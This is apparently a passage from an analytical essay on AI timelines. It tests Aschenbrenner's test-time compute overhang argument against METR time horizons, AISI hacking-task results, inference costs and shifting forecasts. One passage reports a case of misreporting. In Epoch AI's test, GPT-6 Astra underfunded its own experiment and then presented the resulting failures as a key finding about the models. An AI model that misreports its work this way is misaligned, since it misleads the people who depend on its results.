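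The power law suggests that task length grows roughly in proportion to tokens, as Aschenbrenner's table assumes, but that every row needs far more tokens than he gave it. On AISI's way of counting, a month of work would take hundreds of millions of tokens or more. That is at least 6 OOMs above the few hundred tokens he allowed GPT-4, instead of the 4 in his table. The power law also describes only tasks that some agent solved. It estimates how many tokens a model needs for a task it can do, so it doesn't show that a model with a billion tokens will succeed.

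### Where longer thinking fails

Gema and colleagues showed in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (July 2025) that thinking for longer makes answers worse on some tasks. In one question, they told the model that it had an apple and an orange, added an irrelevant probability about their varieties, and asked how many fruits it had. The answer is two, but Claude models became more likely to get such questions wrong as they reasoned for longer, because they tried to use the irrelevant details.

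Longer thinking also can't recover a fact that the model never learned. A mathematician can derive a forgotten formula, but not an obscure person's date of birth. In September 2025, *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* reported that extra reasoning did not reliably improve accuracy on factual questions and often led models to invent more answers. A model that can search the web can look up the missing fact, but then the improvement comes from the search.

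Newer models still show related failures. McFadyen and colleagues tested models from as late as March 2026. On HealthBench, where the models had little to check their answers against, they often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, where they could run the software, they kept their correct answers. This is only indirect evidence about the fruit puzzle, which newer models may well get right. But it suggests that extra thinking is most useful when a model can test its own work, and AISI sees the same pattern across its experiments. Research often lacks such a test, since it can take months to learn whether an idea was good.

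### Whether months of work have arrived

The best agents can now do some software work that would take a person weeks, provided the project is well specified and a program can check the results. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) reported a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because METR had few tasks that long. Of the 19 tasks that would take a person more than 8 hours, the model solved 14 at least once and 4 reliably. Cotra also pointed to agents that had written an imperfect web browser and an imperfect C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months.

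METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and estimates that task length doubles about every 3.6 months. AISI notes that one model used up to a billion tokens on MirrorCode, an Epoch AI test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, and made progress that would have taken an engineer weeks. These results are the best evidence for Aschenbrenner's claim, because they show that agents can stay on course over far more tokens than his claim requires.

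The exact time horizons are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human completion times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that a tenfold increase in task length from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so early growth in the horizon overstated how fast models were improving.

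Models do much worse when the work requires judgment. METR's update also had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI found something similar when it gave models its own employees' tasks. In Hong, Burnham and Bye's *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), the best models met 65% of the requirements, which wasn't good enough for Epoch AI to use the work without corrections. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. A larger budget would not have helped, because GPT-6 Astra didn't notice that anything was wrong. Epoch AI repeated the test in November with newer models, including Anthropic's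 Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. None of the six met its standard for employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

OpenAI's data on its own researchers may be the best guide to ordinary research work. In September 2026, the company's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that its agents could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated that, without help, agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded 79% of the time at checking training runs but failed 75% of the time on complex code for running models.

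A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% time horizon of a few hours at most, while METR's tasks suggest a working week. The gap looks even larger at higher reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that at 80% success, horizons on METR's scale are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam estimated the METR horizons from other benchmark scores. Some of the gap may also come from researchers giving agents vague or impossible tasks, which METR would leave out.

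Still, we should expect a gap in this direction. METR uses self-contained tasks with clear measures of success, and compares models with people who are new to the project. Its time horizons, like Aschenbrenner's token table, therefore leave out what an employee learns over months in a job.

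## Using the overhang in a timeline forecast

A forecaster can convert an overhang into years by dividing its size by the normal rate of progress. At Aschenbrenner's rate of about 1 OOM of effective compute a year, an overhang worth 3 OOMs would bring an ability forward by about three years, and the tenfold gain that Epoch AI estimated for early reasoning models would bring it forward by about one. The result is misleading if the forecast already includes the gain, if the gain is too expensive to use, or if models lack something other than thinking time.

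### Earlier overhang arguments

Andy Jones, who later ran the Hex experiment, made a similar argument about money in a July 2020 post, *Are we in an AI overhang?* GPT-3 had cost a few million dollars to train, and the largest technology companies could afford to spend hundreds of times more. Jones thought GPT-3 might trigger projects 100 times larger within months. Aschenbrenner estimates that GPT-4 used 30 to 100 times as much physical compute as GPT-3, but OpenAI didn't release it until almost three years after GPT-3. A forecaster who assumed that companies would use the overhang immediately would have predicted about the right increase in size, but a couple of years too early.

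The general objection to such arguments is that competing companies rarely leave a large, easy gain unused for long. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a version of it in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that before anyone builds a system that does something extremely well, someone will usually have built one that does it slightly worse, so progress looks continuous.

Test-time compute fits this objection fairly well. OpenAI was probably already developing o1 when Aschenbrenner published, so the gain did not sit unused for long. Labs also could not have achieved it much earlier, because a model trained with the RL method behind R1-Zero learns nothing from problems that the base model never solves. An overhang can still exist under this objection, but it would be short, and labs may already be using it by the time outsiders notice it.

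Using up the test-time compute overhang can also shrink a second overhang, the number of copies of an AI that could run on the computers used to train it. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, had argued that the computers used to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for a year. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a post from January 2025, points out that OpenAI's o3 cost about $3,000 per task at its highest setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. If the first human-level systems are that expensive to run, their owners can afford far fewer copies. Longer thinking leaves fewer chips for running copies, so a forecast can't include the full benefit of both.

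### Counting the same gain twice

Most forecasts extend a trend, and a trend fitted to reasoning models already includes the gains from reasoning training. METR says its original method gave models enough tokens for their success rate to level off, so its time horizons also include much of the gain from longer thinking.

Suppose a model has a 12-hour time horizon and horizons double every 3.5 months, the recent pace. A year later, the trend gives about 130 hours. A forecaster who then multiplies by seven for larger token budgets gets about 900 hours, but has probably counted part of the gain twice. A forecaster can consistently either extend the slower trend from before reasoning models and add the overhang separately, or extend the recent trend and adjust only for budgets larger than any in the data.

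Forecasts in units of effective compute have the same problem, and their inputs are less precise. An audit of *Situational Awareness*, posted on the forum LessWrong in June 2025, checked the essay's numbers against a year of public data and found most of them roughly on track. It estimated that unhobbling adds 0.2 to 0.9 OOMs a year, with a middle value of 0.56. Over four years, unhobbling would multiply effective compute by 6 at the low end and by 4,000 at the high end, a range too wide to confirm or refute much.

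The audit's units are a bigger problem than its range. It treats R1-Zero's rise on AIME from 15.6% to 71.0% (77.9% in the later Nature version) as a 4.5-fold gain, and combines such gains into an estimate of effective compute. But a score 4.5 times as high doesn't mean 4.5 times the compute. On an easier test, the same training might have raised the score from 60% to 90%, only a 1.5-fold gain. The auditor calls the conversion "heuristic and unrigorous", and forecasts shouldn't rely on it at all.

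### A single step or a faster trend

AISI's hacking tests offer a cleaner example, because its original trend held the budget at 2.5 million tokens per task. At that budget, AISI estimated that the 80% time horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In months of progress, the rise from 2 hours to 14 with 50 million tokens comes to:

- 14 ÷ 2 = 7, and log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 doublings
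- 2.8 × 4.7 ≈ 13 months

Someone using the small-budget trend would have expected 14-hour horizons to be about 13 months away, even though a customer willing to pay for up to 20 times the tokens could already have them. The forecast was late because the test had cut the models off too soon, not because the models had suddenly improved.

The 13-month figure is approximate. METR (2026) puts the usual error in its time horizons at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models. If the 14-hour figure alone is off by that much, the estimate ranges from 8 to 18 months. If hacking tasks have the same easy stretch below 30 minutes that Fithian found in METR's software tasks, some of the doublings behind the 4.7-month figure were easier than later ones, and the step from 2 hours to 14 represents more than 13 months of progress.

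AISI found that, for models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens, so the larger budget raises the trend line's slope as well as its level. Applying that increase to the 4.7-month doubling time shortens it to about 2.9 months. After another year at those rates, the larger budget would give a horizon 20 times as long as the smaller one, up from 7 times. At least on hacking tasks, the budget effect is therefore better modeled as a step that grows with each generation of models.

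Progress on software tasks also appears to be speeding up. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had thought that a large increase in RL might produce 8-hour horizons by the summer of 2025, but it did not. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated that horizons on METR's tasks were doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically, and saw no very large jumps. Companies had to build up RL over several generations, which spread the gain over time.

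*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff) measures the time horizon of models, meaning the length of the tasks they can complete, when they must answer without a chain of thought. This horizon has doubled roughly once a year, while the ordinary horizon, with reasoning allowed, doubles every few months. Most of the recent speed therefore depends on models writing out their reasoning, as we would expect from Aschenbrenner's argument. But token budgets alone may not drive the trend, since better training also makes each written step more useful.

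*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, forecast that the faster trend would fade in 2026 or 2027, once RL had become a large share of compute spending. Horizons had been doubling every 3.5 months, or growing about tenfold a year, instead of doubling every 7 months. Two years at the faster rate gives 3.4 extra doublings, which would have taken two more years at the old rate. On this view, the overhang provided a one-time gain equal to two years of progress at the old rate, rather than a lasting increase in the growth rate. One commenter thought the data already showed the faster trend ending, because 80% horizons seemed to have returned to their earlier growth rate after o3.

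By November 2026 the slowdown had not appeared. Faisal estimated that task lengths were still doubling about every 3.6 months. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on METR's figures, Anthropic's scores on a broad capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The factor was 1.4 with all developers included. This does not prove that test-time compute can still produce gains as large as before. *METR Time Horizons* had raised the possibility that AI tools would speed up AI research enough to offset the fading gain from RL, and METR believes that something like this is happening at Anthropic.

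### The cost of each use

Companies pay for longer thinking every time someone uses the model, and Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, argues that this lengthens timelines. In his example, reasoning training adds about 1% to the cost of building a model, but the best scores need 30 times as many tokens, so running the model at that level costs 30 times as much. Higher sales don't reduce this cost per use. He also estimates that RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude of compute as inference for the same improvement. On the AIME competition, going from 20% to 80% took about 100 times the inference compute or 10,000 times the RL compute. Ord concludes that once RL is no longer cheap, companies will have to rely mainly on inference, which gives a model more time to think without making it more intelligent.

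Greenblatt replies in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and “larger tasks use more compute”* that a higher cost may just reflect a larger task. He would look at cost as a share of what a person would charge. Suppose a person charges $100 for an hour-long task and an agent does it for $5. If the next agent does a ten-hour task for $50, the cost is ten times higher but the share is still 5%, and companies can keep going in that direction. If it needs $500, the share has risen to 50% and the gain can't be repeated many times. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, but his charts use invented data, so the post doesn't show whether he was right.

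In AISI's figures, the horizon was 7 times as long with up to 20 times the tokens, so the token limit per hour of human work rose almost threefold. Most of the increase went on larger tasks, and Ord's argument is about the remaining factor of three.

METR's software tasks allow a fuller test, but two analyses of them disagree. In December 2025, Ord used a METR chart of each model's time horizon at different spending limits, and divided each limit by the horizon to get an hourly rate. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour for 2-hour tasks. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour, nearly three times a human engineer's rate of $120. Ord warned that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates based on o1 and could be several times too high.

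A 2026 analysis on LessWrong compared the cost of a model's tokens with the cost of a person doing the same task. On completed tasks close to each model's 50% horizon, the tokens typically cost about 3% as much as the person, with no upward trend across model generations. Capping spending at 1/32 of the human cost barely changed the speed of progress, and horizons still doubled about every three months.

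The two methods differ because a spending limit has to cover the most expensive tasks that contribute to a horizon, and some of those are much longer than the horizon. The one- to two-hour tasks that GPT-5 completed typically cost $1.29 each, but Ord's method needs a limit of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. According to the analysis, his method overstates typical costs by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model.

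On METR's tasks, the task-by-task method is better because it compares the two costs on the same piece of work. Its 3% figure still understates the AI's cost, since it leaves out failed attempts. If half of all attempts fail at the same cost, each success costs about 6% of a person's fee, plus the cost of checking which attempts succeeded. Checking costs little for software with automatic tests, but for a research plan it could cost more than the tokens.

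If an agent costs 6% as much as a person, a company could spend about 16 times more per task before the two cost the same. That is 1.2 OOMs, well short of Aschenbrenner's 4. This limit can rise, because some buyers will pay more than the human rate for faster work and inference prices are falling, by about tenfold a year according to the January 2025 post on inference scaling. In a comment on that post, the writer Gwern agreed that extra search quickly runs into diminishing returns, but added that labs can train the next model on the best results of expensive runs. Part of the repeated cost then becomes a one-off training cost, which weakens Ord's conclusion about timelines.

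### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who had questioned Aschenbrenner about the overhang in 2024, raised a different obstacle in his June 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He argued that people are valuable at work less for their raw intelligence than for their ability to build up context, study their own failures and improve with practice, whereas a model starts every session from the same point. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes, a method that would teach nobody to play, however good the notes were. Patel guessed that it would take until about 2032 for AI to learn on the job as easily as a person across white-collar work.

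Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, researchers at Anthropic, had told Patel on his podcast that this might not matter much. Even if algorithms stopped improving, they argued, companies could collect data on each white-collar job and train models to do it within about five years. Patel doubted it, because much of what an employee learns is specific to one workplace. Another reply is that notes work better than the saxophone example suggests. The agents in AISI's experiments relied on their own summaries and still solved tasks that they could not finish on smaller budgets. But those tasks gave clear feedback and required no knowledge of a particular employer. According to Newsroom America, the training itself is also hard to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

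If a job needs both long thinking and experience gained at work, the forecast of when models can do it depends on whichever ability arrives later. If models could think for long enough in 2027 but could not learn from experience until 2030, bringing the first date forward by 13 months would not let them do such jobs any sooner. Patel's argument also implies a separate overhang, since he expects a sudden jump in the value of models once they can learn on the job and copies can pool what they have learned.

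### How forecasters moved

Public forecasts changed little in response to reasoning models. According to *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, when OpenAI announced o3, the date for strong AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus moved one year earlier, to mid-2031, and the date on Manifold, a prediction market, moved from 2030 to 2029. Both shifts were within the range of earlier fluctuations, and forecasters may already have expected something like o1. A tenfold gain should also move the date by one year if progress runs at one order of magnitude a year, but the forecasts are too noisy for the match to mean much.

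In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, a model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her prediction now looked much too conservative.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts in stages. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to 75%. In the spring, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using it for coding.

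The group had based its model on METR's time horizons, but by August it wanted alternatives. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that nobody knows which time horizon would amount to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. This makes it hard to turn token budgets into dates, even with a perfect measurement of the horizon. The group added methods based on how much AI speeds up engineers and on company revenue, and its dates moved only slightly.

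Three months later, the forecast dates were much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this milestone as the point when a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human team and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only even odds of reaching the first milestone before 2029.

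Lifland and colleagues' biggest reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, which had less than a 4% chance in their most aggressive model. Extending the recent rate of progress, with no further acceleration, also put the milestone in July or September 2027, depending on whether they allowed for uncertainty in the model's parameters.

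The evidence for so large a change is thin. METR would not be surprised by a true overall figure of 1.3 or 3, and outsiders can't check its reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Naam objects that OpenAI's internal task horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. Both sides could be right if AI speeds up the parts of research that a program can check and people still do the rest.

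Aschenbrenner's 2027 date therefore looks much more plausible than it did in early 2025, but mostly for a reason other than the overhang. Reasoning models were two years old by the autumn of 2026, and the August forecasts already included their gains, so they can't explain why the forecast dates moved so far by November. They contributed indirectly by making possible the agents that now help with research. The best estimates of the direct effect of longer thinking are one year, implied by Epoch AI's tenfold gain, and 13 months, from AISI's hacking tests. These two figures overlap to an unknown degree, and even their sum is less than the three years that Aschenbrenner's 3 OOMs would have saved.
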